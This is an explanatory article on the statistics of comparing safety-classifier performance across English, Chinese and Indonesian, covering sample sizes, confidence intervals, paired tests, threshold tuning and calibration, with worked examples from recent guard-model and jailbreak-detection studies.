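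The recalls aren't known yet, so the evaluator should choose which gap to detect based on what size of gap would matter in use. If a 5-point gap would change a decision about launching, 300 Chinese texts are too few to detect it.

Most existing test sets are smaller than this. Kreutzer and colleagues found that most multilingual test sets for generated text have fewer than 500 prompts per language. In one of their experiments, GPT-4o compared the answers of two chatbots in 23 languages. A few prompts were enough to show a difference in Hebrew, where one chatbot won far more often, but 300 were too few in Chinese, where the two were close. The number needed depends on the size of the difference, so no single figure is right for every language.

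Small tests also exaggerate the gaps they detect. With English recall at 90% on 1,000 texts, Newcombe's interval excludes zero only if the classifier catches 49 or fewer of the 60 Indonesian texts, an observed gap of at least 8.3 points. If the true gap is 5 points, the test will detect it about 28% of the time, and the measured gap will then be at least two thirds too large. Card and colleagues warn that the same exaggeration occurs when researchers publish only significant results. The 10-point Indonesian gap may therefore be an overestimate, particularly if the evaluator tested several languages and is reporting the worst.

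#### Why more English texts soon stop helping

English texts are cheap, so it's tempting to make up for a small Indonesian set by adding more of them. But the variance of the gap is the sum of two parts, one for each language:

$$\text{variance of the gap} = \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{n_{\text{English}}} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{n_{\text{Indonesian}}}$$

With 1,000 English and 60 Indonesian texts, the English part is 3% of the total. Removing it altogether would hardly change the result.

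| English texts | Indonesian texts | Margin on the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | ±12.7 |
| 200 | 60 | ±10.9 |
| 1,000 | 60 | ±10.3 |
| 10,000 | 60 | ±10.1 |
| 1,000 | 120 | ±7.4 |
| 1,000 | 300 | ±4.9 |

*Margins are 1.96 standard errors, by the textbook formula.*

Adding 9,000 English texts narrows the margin of error on the difference between English and Indonesian by 0.2 points, while adding 60 Indonesian texts narrows it by 2.9. If the evaluator had divided the same 1,360 texts equally among the three languages, that margin would have been about 4.6 points. Even with unlimited English texts, the evaluator would need about 400 Indonesian texts to tell 85% from 90%.

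Finding harmful texts by random sampling can be slow. If 1 in 100 Indonesian messages is harmful, an evaluator has to label about 19,700 randomly chosen messages to find 197 harmful ones. Keyword searches and user reports are much faster, but they produce a biased sample, and collecting more texts the same way doesn't remove the bias. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrate this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using a set of chatbot conversations in which users had graded every response. They drew samples that included rejected responses about twice as often as others, then analysed them as if they were random. The error in the average grade persisted as the samples grew, and far fewer than 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true average. Weighting the texts can correct this bias if the evaluator knows each text's chance of selection,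 but those chances are unknown for posts reported by users.

#### Stretching a small number of human labels

When texts are plentiful but native speakers' time is short, an evaluator can have an LLM judge label every text and have people label a random sample. Prediction-powered inference then takes the judge's average over all the texts and corrects it by the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels in the sample. In Arawjo's simulations, when the judge's labels had a squared correlation of 0.4 with the human ones, 100 human labels were about as useful as 150 would be without the judge. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2.

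The method suits averages, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are harmful. Recall is less straightforward, because the labels also determine which texts belong in the denominator. Arawjo's software doesn't report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, so it can't help with a language for which the evaluator has only a handful of annotated texts.

### Safe texts need their own count

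The false positive rate depends only on safe texts, so comparing it across languages takes a separate calculation, and the required samples can be larger. Telling a rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 432 safe texts in each language. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,316, although the rate doubles in both cases. Most messages on most platforms are safe, so a random sample will contain many safe texts.

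Suppose the Indonesian set has 60 safe texts and the classifier flags none of them. The textbook formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 60 texts are enough to prove the classifier never raises a false alarm. Bowyer and colleagues use zero-width intervals like this one as an argument against the formula. The Wilson interval is 0% to 6.0%. On a platform with 100,000 safe Indonesian messages a day, that is between 0 and 6,000 false alarms a day.

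Zero errors in 60 texts is therefore decent evidence against an error rate of 10%, but not against a rate of 2%, which would produce no errors about 30% of the time. The classifier would have to label 381 safe texts without a false alarm to bring the top of the Wilson interval down to 1%. The same arithmetic applies to harmful texts, so a classifier that catches 60 out of 60 may still miss 6% of threats.

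The Wilson formula doesn't apply to F1, which isn't a simple share of either the harmful or the safe texts. Bowyer and colleagues use the observed counts to simulate thousands of plausible versions of the four-way table of correct and incorrect results, calculate F1 for each, and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. In their tests, these intervals were close to their stated coverage, while those from resampling the original texts were too narrow.

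### What pairing gains

A parallel test set makes it possible to learn more from the same number of texts. Suppose an evaluator has 200 harmful texts in both English and Indonesian, with these results:

| | Caught in Indonesian | Missed in Indonesian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in English | 156 | 24 | 180 |
| Missed in English | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

Recall is 90% in English and 82% in Indonesian. McNemar's test uses only the 32 texts whose results differ between the languages, because the other 168 don't show which language does better. The classifier caught 24 of the 32 only in English and 8 only in Indonesian. If language made no difference, each of these texts would be equally likely to be caught only in English or only in Indonesian, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8, in either direction, would be about 0.007. This p-value is strong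 evidence of a gap on these texts.

If we treat the 200 pairs as two unrelated sets of texts, the gap is 8 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 14.8. The Bonett–Price method, which accounts for the pairing and is the one Arawjo recommends for small paired tests, gives an interval of 2.4 to 13.5. Two unrelated sets would need about 300 texts each to be as precise as these 200 pairs.

The gain comes from difficulty that the two versions share, which cancels out when each text is compared with its own translation. The more often the results agree, the greater the gain. Card and colleagues show the same pattern when comparing two models on one test set. For true recalls of 90% and 85%:

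| Share of pairs with different results | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 307 |
| 16% | 495 |
| 22% | 683 |

If misses in the two languages were unrelated, 22% of pairs would differ and pairing would save nothing. An evaluator won't know the share of differing pairs in advance, but a pilot of about 50 pairs gives a rough estimate. The saving applies only to the parallel texts, so the number of native texts needed still comes from the earlier table.

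When very few pairs differ, the exact test gives p-values that are slightly too high. For samples under 100, Arawjo recommends a variant called mid-p, which counts the observed split at half weight. For the 24-to-8 split, mid-p lowers the p-value from 0.007 to 0.005.

### Eighteen calls to a helpline

In the 2026 study *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues trained classifiers on transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. Operators had assessed each caller's risk during the call. The researchers also machine-translated the transcripts into English to compare classifiers on the same calls in both languages.

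The high-risk test set has 60 calls, and 18 of them are high-risk. The main English classifier caught 16 of the 18 and the main Arabic classifier caught 12, a difference of 22 percentage points.

| | High-risk calls caught | Recall | 95% Wilson interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 12 of 18 | 66.7% | 43.7% to 83.7% | 3 of 42 |
| English translation | 16 of 18 | 88.9% | 67.2% to 96.9% | 6 of 42 |

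Ma and colleagues report the intervals and conclude that the two languages "cannot be told apart". They point out that a single call moves recall by more than five points. By Newcombe's method, the 22-point gap has an interval from about −5 to 47 points. Someone reading only the percentages might decide to translate every call before classifying it.

The study uses the same calls in both languages but has no paired test. A paired test wouldn't have changed the conclusion. The Arabic classifier missed six calls and the English one missed two. If both English misses were also Arabic misses, four calls would differ, all in favour of English, and the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125. If the two classifiers missed entirely different calls, the split would be six to two and the p-value 0.29. Any other overlap would give a p-value between these two.

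If the true recalls were 67% and 89%, two unpaired test sets would need about 52 high-risk calls each to detect the difference with 80% power. Three in ten of the study's calls were high-risk, so each set would need about 170 calls rather than 60. Even then, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of language, because the two classifiers started from different base models, one built mainly for Arabic and one for general use.

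The Wilson intervals keep this study from misleading readers about Arabic. Its other comparisons are harder to judge because Ma and colleagues report AUROC and AUPRC without intervals, and they say readers should treat those figures as descriptive.

### Several versions of one prompt

All the calculations so far assume that each text in a language is a separate piece of evidence, but paraphrases of one prompt are not. If a classifier misses a threat because it doesn't recognize a slang word, it will probably also miss four rewordings that keep the word.

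Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the precision of a maths test depends on the number of templates used to generate its problems. When each test had 100 problems from 100 different templates, scores varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, more than three times as large.

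The design effect, a formula from survey statistics, estimates how much information such repetition costs. For $m$ versions of each prompt, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within one prompt, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the number of independent texts they are worth. Suppose the 60 Indonesian texts turn out to be five versions each of 12 prompts, with a $\rho$ of 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 60 texts are worth 20. The Wilson interval for 80% recall widens to 58% to 92%, and the interval for the gap to English now includes zero.

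The value of $\rho$ has to be estimated from data. Qiu found 0.74 for the maths templates and about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. Paraphrases of a threat are probably closer to the maths templates, but a pilot with a few versions of each of several dozen prompts would give a better estimate. Adding new prompts is nearly always more useful than adding versions of existing ones.

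Translations of a text also count as versions of it, not as independent texts. Miller examined MGSM, a maths test with the same 250 questions in ten languages. The standard error of the overall score was 0.86 points when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent and 1.62 points, or 1.88 times as large, when translations were grouped. Sharing prompts across languages therefore makes an average over languages less certain than the number of prompts suggests, but it also makes pairing useful for measuring the difference between two languages.

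The gaps in a table also depend on one another when they all use English as the reference. If the English sample happened to contain unusually easy threats, the Chinese and Indonesian gaps would both be too large. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a paired study across languages, therefore uses an analysis that preserves the dependence created by the shared prompts and by the shared English reference.

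#### The bootstrap and its limits

The bootstrap is a general way to do this by simulation. From a test set of 200 parallel prompts, the computer draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates recall in every language and all the gaps, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It draws whole prompts, each with all its paraphrases and translations, because drawing single texts would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents in several languages, draws whole scenarios so that repeated runs of one scenario stay together.

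The bootstrap works with almost any measure, including F1 and AUROC, but it only resamples the existing texts. If the classifier got all 60 safe texts right, every simulated sample will also be perfect, and the interval will again be 0% to 0%. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 items and strongly advises against using them at that size.

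Having few groups causes the same problem even if there are many texts. In Qiu's maths example, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with 10 templates. The figure was 53% for programming tasks from two projects and zero for tasks from one project, because a single project gives no information about how much projects differ. To correct this, Qiu estimates $\rho$ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For the maths problems, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time when scoring counted single attempts.

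For 60 Indonesian texts from 60 separate prompts, the Wilson and Newcombe intervals are a better choice than the bootstrap. With several hundred prompts in each language and several versions of each prompt, the bootstrap is probably the easiest method to get right.

### Partial pooling with only three languages

Partial pooling estimates each language's result partly from the other languages' results, and relies on them more when that language's own sample is small. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes it as a middle course between merging all the groups and analysing each one separately, and as particularly useful when sample sizes are uneven. It therefore seems well suited to a test with 1,000, 300 and 60 texts in its three languages.

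In the standard version that Kawano and colleagues build on, the estimate for a language is a weighted average of its own recall and a shared mean:

$$\text{estimate} = \gamma \times \text{own recall} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{shared mean}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}$$

Here $d$ is the sampling variance of the language's measured recall, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true recall between languages. A large test set makes $d$ small, so the estimate for English stays almost exactly at its measured 90%. Indonesian has a large $d$, so its estimate moves towards the mean.

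How far it moves depends on $\sigma$, which nobody knows.

| Assumed $\sigma$ | Weight on Indonesian's own recall | Estimate for Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 13% | 87.0% |
| 5 points | 48% | 83.5% |
| 10 points | 79% | 81.3% |

Three languages are too few to show even roughly how much recall varies between languages; dozens would be enough. If true recalls follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to six times it, even before counting the sampling error in each recall. The evaluator therefore has to choose $\sigma$ mostly by assumption, and changing it within the range in the table moves the result for Indonesian from clearly below an 85% minimum to clearly above it.

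The method also assumes that the languages resemble one another, which is what the evaluation is meant to test. English and Chinese both have far more training text than Indonesian, so there is reason to expect the classifier to do worse in Indonesian than its average for the other two. Kawano and colleagues note that the model's assumptions matter most in the smallest groups, because those groups' estimates rely most on data from the others. The method improved the estimates in their own tests, which used 34 types of task and 63 groups of conversations. It could be equally useful for a classifier tested in 40 languages, or for 12 types of harm within Indonesian.

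For three languages, an evaluator should report each language's own recall with its Wilson interval as the main result, and show any partially pooled estimate for several values of $\sigma$. Collecting another 140 harmful Indonesian texts would narrow the margin on the English–Indonesian gap from about 10 points to about 6, without any assumption about how much languages vary.

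## Measuring the gap and setting the threshold

An interval shows how precisely an evaluator has measured a gap, but not whether they chose the right measure. On the same texts, a classifier can have a 20-point gap in recall and no gap in AUROC. Which measure matters depends on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform.

### What each measure can answer

| Measure | Question it answers | Weakness when comparing languages |
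|---|---|---|
| Recall and false positive rate at the deployed threshold | How much harm gets through today, and how many safe texts does the classifier stop? | Either rate alone can mislead |
| Recall at a fixed false positive rate | How much harm would it catch if false alarms were equally common in every language? | Needs a separate threshold and many safe texts in each language |
| AUROC | How well does it rank harmful texts above safe ones? | Ignores the threshold |
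| AUPRC | How precise are its flags across all thresholds? | Changes with prevalence |
| F1 | How good are precision and recall together? | Changes with prevalence and hides which error is more common |
| Calibration | Does a score of 0.8 mean the same in each language? | Shows little about ranking |
| Worst-language result | How badly off are the least protected users? | Small test sets often come out worst by luck |
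| Agreement between versions of a text | Does a text get the same label in every language? | Counts shared mistakes as successes |

When deciding whether to launch, the main result should be recall and the false positive rate at the deployed threshold, because they describe what users will experience. Leaving out either one can reverse the conclusion. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested moderation systems in 11 languages on veiled hate speech and on harmless look-alikes, such as posts arguing against it. A system based on a word list mostly flagged more harmless posts in the languages where it missed less hate speech, with a rank correlation of −0.91 between false alarms and misses across languages.

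The smaller of two guard models in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) has a gap that is easy to overlook if one checks only recall.

| Language group | Harmful prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The model has a recall of 91% in Southeast Asian languages, but it also blocks nearly two thirds of the safe prompts. The size of the gap between languages also depends on which English results are used as the reference. The accompanying text compares the table's false positive rates with a rate of 4.3% on a separate group of English benchmarks, which makes the model look five times worse in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The rate for those three languages is practically the same as the one in the table's English row.

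An average can hide a failure in one language, so *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports its multilingual scores by language. But the lowest of many scores is partly low by chance. If a classifier had a true recall of 90% in each of 20 languages and an evaluator tested it on 60 harmful texts per language, the lowest measured recall would be about 82% on average. The lowest score therefore needs its own confidence interval, and a new test set if an important decision depends on it.

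### How prevalence changes F1

Writing $R$ for recall, $F$ for the false positive rate and $\pi$ for prevalence, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F + \pi}$$

The classifier in the first example, with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, had an F1 of 0.77 on a test set in which one-tenth of the texts were harmful. With the same two rates, its F1 would be 0.92 if half the texts were harmful and 0.26 if one in a hundred were. If half the English test texts are harmful but only a tenth of the Indonesian ones are, the classifier will show an F1 gap of 16 points even if it has these same rates in both languages.

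To correct for this, an evaluator can put each language's measured recall and false positive rate into the formula with the same $\pi$, ideally the prevalence expected in use. AUPRC has the same problem, which the evaluator can fix by reweighting the safe texts so that prevalence matches across languages.

F1 can also be fairly high for a classifier that flags nearly everything, if harmful texts are common. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a detector that needs no training. A multilingual model turns each incoming prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector compares this list with those of 13,811 known English jailbreak prompts and uses the similarity to the closest one as the score. The researchers translated their four English benchmarks into Chinese, Russian and Arabic with Google Translate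 and the open model M2M100.

On the most varied benchmark, the detector's best F1 in English was 0.71. At the threshold that produced this score, it caught 98.9% of harmful texts but also flagged 95.8% of safe ones. About 55% of the texts were harmful, so flagging every text would also have scored 0.71. In Chinese, the best F1 was again about 0.71, with more than 98% of safe texts flagged. Someone comparing F1 scores would find no gap between the languages and would not see that the detector was useless in both.

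The results look very different when the false positive rate is held to about 1%.

| Benchmark | Recall, English | Recall, Chinese (M2M100) | Recall, Chinese (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that mostly follow familiar templates | 91.9% | 80.1% | 87.7% |
| Varied harmful prompts | 3.3% | 4.5% | 5.3% |

On the template attacks, recall is 12 points lower in Chinese with one translator and 4 points lower with the other, so much of the language gap may come from the translation. On the varied prompts, recall is slightly higher in Chinese, but the detector misses about 19 of every 20 harmful prompts. A small gap is reassuring only if recall is acceptable in both languages.

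### Equal AUROC, unequal protection

AUROC has the advantage of not depending on prevalence when comparing languages, but it also doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose a classifier's English scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for harmful texts and 0 for safe ones. In Indonesian, every score is 0.5 lower. The operator uses a threshold of 1.645 for both languages.

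| | English | Indonesian, all scores 0.5 lower | Indonesian, only harmful scores 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Recall at 1.645 | 64% | 44% | 44% |
| False positive rate at 1.645 | 5% | 1.6% | 5% |
| Recall at 1.145 | – | 64% | 64% |
| False positive rate at 1.145 | – | 5% | 12.6% |

Lowering all the scores by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, but the classifier catches 20 fewer of every 100 threats at the same threshold. Lowering the Indonesian threshold by 0.5 removes the gap.

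In the last column, only the harmful texts score lower. Recall at the shared threshold is again 44%, but the lower threshold raises the false positive rate to 12.6%. Here the classifier is worse at telling Indonesian threats from safe texts, so moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. An evaluator who reports recall alone cannot tell these two situations apart. The false positive rate at the shared threshold gives an early clue, because it falls along with recall when all the scores are lower.

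Even when AUROC falls, it can understate the loss at strict thresholds, because it also averages over loose thresholds that no operator would use. For the template attacks translated with M2M100, Alanova and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.981 in Chinese and 0.993 in English, a difference of about one point. Recall at a 1% false positive rate differs by 12 points.

Their main results table gives a much lower Chinese AUROC for the same test, 0.855, which can't be right. At one threshold, the detector caught 93.0% of the Chinese attacks and flagged 5.7% of the safe texts. Every caught attack scored higher than every unflagged safe text, so the detector ranks at least 0.930 × 0.943 = 87.7% of the pairs of attacks and safe texts correctly, and the AUROC must be at least 0.877. This check works for any evaluation that reports AUROC alongside recall and a false positive rate.

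Recall at a fixed false positive rate shows how well a classifier could perform with a separate threshold for each language, and it measures performance at the strict thresholds that operators use. However, it depends on very few texts. One of the four benchmarks has 100 safe prompts, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm, and a single unusual prompt can determine the threshold.

### Calibration in a second language

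*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the guard model Qwen3Guard had a high AUPRC but was considerably worse calibrated than a competitor, and was more often wrong with over 90% confidence. An operator who sets a threshold by treating scores as probabilities, such as "block anything that is 90% likely to be harmful", needs good calibration as well as good ranking.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how calibration carries over to Indonesian and Chinese. Du and colleagues tested 25 open models that choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. They used 14 languages and 17 kinds of task, only two of which concern harmful requests or toxicity. For each model, they found the confidence threshold above which 95% of its English answers were correct, then applied it to translations of the same questions.

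| | Indonesian | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy from English, in points | −2.3 | −2.2 | −7.8 |
| Change in confidence from English, in points | −0.8 | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers at the English threshold | 93.4% | 93.1% | 90.0% |

The models made more mistakes outside English, but their confidence fell by less than their accuracy. The English threshold therefore let through 6.6% errors in Indonesian and 6.9% in Chinese, instead of the intended 5%. An operator might accept these modest increases. But the averages over all tasks probably understate the problem for risk classifiers, because on the safety tasks alone, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3 on average across the 13 languages other than English.

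A stricter threshold restores 95% accuracy but leaves more texts for someone else to decide. The models could accept 78.1% of answers in Indonesian, compared with 85.4% for the same questions in English. In Chinese they could accept 72.0%, compared with 83.7% for the same questions in English. Confidence separated right from wrong answers less well in Chinese than in Indonesian, although Chinese has far more training text.

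Du and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They measured the effect with expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and the share of correct answers across bands of answers grouped by confidence. Fitting the constant on 500 labelled items in each language lowered the error from 4.1% to 2.9%, but fitting it on 50 items brought no improvement. A constant fitted on English overcorrected in the other languages, where the model went from 2.7 points overconfident on average to 2.1 points underconfident.

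Temperature scaling pulls probabilities towards the middle or pushes them towards the extremes. If Indonesian scores are all too low, correcting them requires adding a constant to the raw scores, which temperature scaling can't do. It also can't change any decision if the threshold for harm is a probability of 0.5, because every text stays on the same side of 0.5. Better calibration after temperature scaling is therefore no evidence of a smaller gap in recall.

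### One threshold or several

A single threshold is simple to operate and explain. Texts with the same score get the same treatment, and the system doesn't have to identify the language first, which is unreliable for short or code-mixed messages. People can also exploit separate thresholds if adding a few words in another language makes the system switch to a more lenient one.

But equal scores justify equal treatment only if they indicate the same likelihood of harm in each language. In the invented example where all Indonesian scores are 0.5 lower, an Indonesian text scoring 1.3 is as likely to be harmful as an English one scoring 1.8, if harmful texts are equally common in both languages. The single threshold blocks the English text and lets the Indonesian one through. If a classifier's scores run lower in one language, separate thresholds are fairer, provided the evaluator has enough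 texts to set them properly.

The operator also has to decide whether the thresholds should equalize recall or the false alarm rate across languages. If the classifier ranks texts less well in Indonesian than in English, no Indonesian threshold will match English on both. For messages about planned violence, an operator might match recall and accept more false alarms. For ordinary insults, it may be more sensible to match the false alarm rate and miss more insults.

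Maximizing F1 avoids this decision, but it is a poor way to do so because the threshold then depends on the share of harmful texts in the tuning set. *FanarGuard* (2025), for example, chose the thresholds for its Arabic moderation filter by maximizing F1 on the training data. With the English scores in the example, maximizing F1 on a set that is half harmful gives a threshold of about 0.84, which flags 20% of safe texts. On a set that is one-tenth harmful, it gives about 1.69, which flags 4.6%. Most messages on a platform are safe, so a threshold tuned on a balanced set can produce many false alarms.

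#### Tuning on too few texts

Suppose the evaluator wants a false positive rate of 5% in Indonesian and has 60 safe texts for tuning. They set the threshold so that it flags exactly three. The measured rate is then 5% by construction, but the true rate depends on where those three scores happened to fall. With the normal distributions from the example:

| Safe Indonesian texts used for tuning | True false positive rate, 95% range | Resulting recall |
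|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0% to 11.5% | 38% to 79% |
| 200 | 2.4% to 8.4% | 51% to 73% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 59% to 68% |

When the threshold is tuned on 60 texts, the true rate will exceed the 5% target about 42% of the time. Whether tuning is worth that risk depends on how wrong the English threshold is. If Indonesian scores are 0.5 lower, keeping the English threshold gives a recall of 44%, and tuning on 60 texts will give a lower recall only about 7% of the time. If the scores aren't lower, the English threshold was already right and tuning just adds random error.

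*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tuned thresholds for voice-assistant commands on real data to keep errors among accepted answers within 5%. With the threshold tuned on English, the error rate reached 11% in Albanian, the worst language. Thresholds tuned on about 80 items in each language still missed the 5% target 47% of the time on average over 200 random splits.

Du and colleagues' results suggest how many labels are needed to set a better threshold than one borrowed from English. The target was again 95% accuracy among accepted answers, and all figures are for items not used to set the threshold.

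| Source of the threshold | Indonesian | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| English items | 93.3% | 92.9% | 89.9% |
| 50 items in the language | 93.7% | 93.6% | 93.4% |
| 200 items in the language | 94.7% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| 500 items in the language | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

Setting the threshold with 50 labels gained 3.5 points in Tamil but only 0.4 in Indonesian, where the English threshold was already fairly close. These are averages over many random draws, so a single draw of 50 could easily do worse than the English threshold in Indonesian. Around 200 labels look like a reasonable minimum for languages this close to English. A strict limit on false alarms needs more, such as the 381 safe texts calculated earlier for a 1% limit.

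When harm is rare, an evaluator can set a threshold for a target false-alarm rate without labels, by flagging that share of all messages. If 1% of Indonesian messages are harmful, a threshold that flags 5% of all messages flags between 4.0% and 5.1% of the safe ones, whatever its recall. A platform can run this on 100,000 recent messages at little cost. The method is unreliable when the target is close to the share of messages that are harmful. If 1% are harmful and the threshold flags 1%, the flagged messages could be nearly all harmful or nearly all safe. Measuring recall still requires labelled harmful messages.

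A threshold can fail on new kinds of text as well as new languages. Alanova and colleagues set a single threshold of 0.66, meant to keep false alarms near 1%. On one of their English benchmarks, even a stricter threshold of 0.725 flagged 28% of safe texts. To reach 1% in English, they needed thresholds between about 0.68 and 0.81, depending on the benchmark. On the template attacks, the 1% thresholds for English and Chinese differed by less than 0.02. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), a test of classifiers for images with text, neither tuned system stayed within its false-alarm target on average when the data changed. A platform should therefore tune and test the threshold on its own messages.

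### When agreement rises because a classifier fails

Cross-lingual robustness can be measured without labelled data by checking how often a classifier gives the English, Indonesian and Chinese versions of a text the same label. This measure seems direct, but a classifier can score perfectly by giving every text the same label.

Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026) observed almost exactly this in *HerHealthEval*. They asked a language model whether women's health questions were routine or meant the person should see a doctor. The test had 540 matched questions in each of English, French and Arabic, and 174 of them belonged in the "see a doctor" category. Each case appeared in six versions, including a clinical, an everyday and a worried one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples in all three languages.

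| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After correcting the training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See a doctor" cases missed, French | 63.2% | 99.4% | 57.2% |
| "See a doctor" cases missed, Arabic | 63.8% | 99.4% | 55.8% |
| Same label for all six versions, French | 54.4% | 97.8% | 46.7% |
| Same label for all six versions, Arabic | 45.6% | 96.7% | 42.2% |
| Accuracy, French | 68.5% | 64.6% | 67.7% |

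The fine-tuned model labeled nearly every French and Arabic question routine, missing 173 of the 174 non-routine questions in each language. Its labels still agreed between those two languages 99.1% of the time, and consistency across the six versions roughly doubled, so either measure alone would make the model look very successful. Accuracy in French fell by only four points, because always answering "routine" is right 64.4% of the time.

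The training labels caused the problem. The researchers had used a rule based on English keywords to decide which training examples involved seeing a doctor, and it marked most of the French and Arabic examples as routine. When they copied the label from each English original to its translations, the model missed fewer cases than it had before any fine-tuning, but its consistency fell to the lowest level of the three.

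The share of questions with the same label in all three languages did fall, from 84.6% to 80.4%, because the model hadn't collapsed in English. That drop was a warning sign, but it wouldn't appear if a model failed the same way in every language.

Correcting agreement for chance helps, as kappa does for annotators. If a model labels 99.5% of texts as routine in each of two languages, its labels will match 99% of the time even if its few other labels are random. It is better to use only harmful texts and count how many the classifier catches in both languages, in only one, or in neither. In the earlier example of 200 parallel threats, the labels agreed on 168, but the classifier missed 12 of those in both languages.

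### A filled-in report table

The table below shows how an evaluator could report one classifier's results in three languages. All the figures are invented, and some come from the earlier examples.

| | English | Chinese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of native texts | App messages, March to May | App messages, March to May | App messages, March to May |
| Source of parallel texts | One third originals, rest edited translations | One third originals, rest edited translations | One third originals, rest edited translations |
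| Agreement between annotators (kappa) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Separate texts used to choose it | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful native texts caught | 900 of 1,000 | 261 of 300 | 48 of 60 |
| Recall | 90% (88.0 to 91.7) | 87% (82.7 to 90.3) | 80% (68.2 to 88.2) |
| Safe native texts flagged | 100 of 2,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 8 of 400 |
| False positive rate | 5.0% (4.1 to 6.0) | 4.0% (3.0 to 5.4) | 2.0% (1.0 to 3.9) |
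| Parallel harmful texts caught | 180 of 200 | 174 of 200 | 164 of 200 |
| Caught only in English / only in this language | – | 14 / 8 | 24 / 8 |
| Paired gap in recall (English minus this language) | – | 3 points (−1.8 to 7.7) | 8 points (2.4 to 13.5) |
| Parallel safe texts flagged only in English / only in this language, of 400 | – | 9 / 6 | 14 / 4 |
| Paired gap in false positive rate (English minus this language) | – | 0.8 points (−1.3 to 2.8) | 2.5 points (0.3 to 4.7) |

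*Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, by the Wilson method for single rates and the Bonett–Price method for paired gaps.*

The row on parallel texts should say who or what translated them, because this can change the measured gap considerably. On one set of reading questions, the models Du and colleagues tested averaged 98.8% in English and 92.9% on a human translation into Indonesian. When a language model translated the same questions, the Indonesian score was 98.2%. Scores were higher on the language model's translations in all 23 such comparisons, perhaps because they stayed closer to the English. An evaluator who relied on language-model translations could miss most of a gap.

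In the invented results, the recall gap for Chinese is still inconclusive. In Indonesian, the classifier catches fewer threats and also raises fewer false alarms, on both native and parallel texts. Generally lower scores in Indonesian would produce this pattern, so a lower threshold may close at least part of the gap. The evaluator should choose that threshold on Indonesian texts that aren't in the table, then rerun the test.

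## What tests of existing classifiers have found

Most tests find that risk classifiers work better in English than in Indonesian or Chinese, but the size of the gap varies between tests, even for the same classifier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists an F1 about 17 points lower in Indonesian than in English for Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard model. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of only 3 points for the same model on one set of prompts, and slightly better performance in Indonesian on another.

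Few test sets cover all three languages. RTP-LX does, but it measures toxicity rather than harm in general. SEA-SafeguardBench has English and Indonesian but no Chinese, while PolyGuardPrompts and RabakBench have Chinese but no Indonesian. A classifier's Chinese and Indonesian scores therefore usually come from different texts, so the difference between them doesn't measure a gap between the languages.

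### English and Indonesian in SEA-SafeguardBench

Tasawong and colleagues tested 24 models on prompts, and 20 of them on chatbot responses as well, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Nine of the 24 are general language models that received a list of harm categories, and the rest are guard models and commercial services.

The test set has a general part and two cultural parts. For the general part, the researchers used Google's service to translate 600 prompts with responses from three English benchmarks. Native speakers then edited every translation. They could make the wording ruder where that sounded more natural, so some translations may be blunter than the originals and easier to classify.

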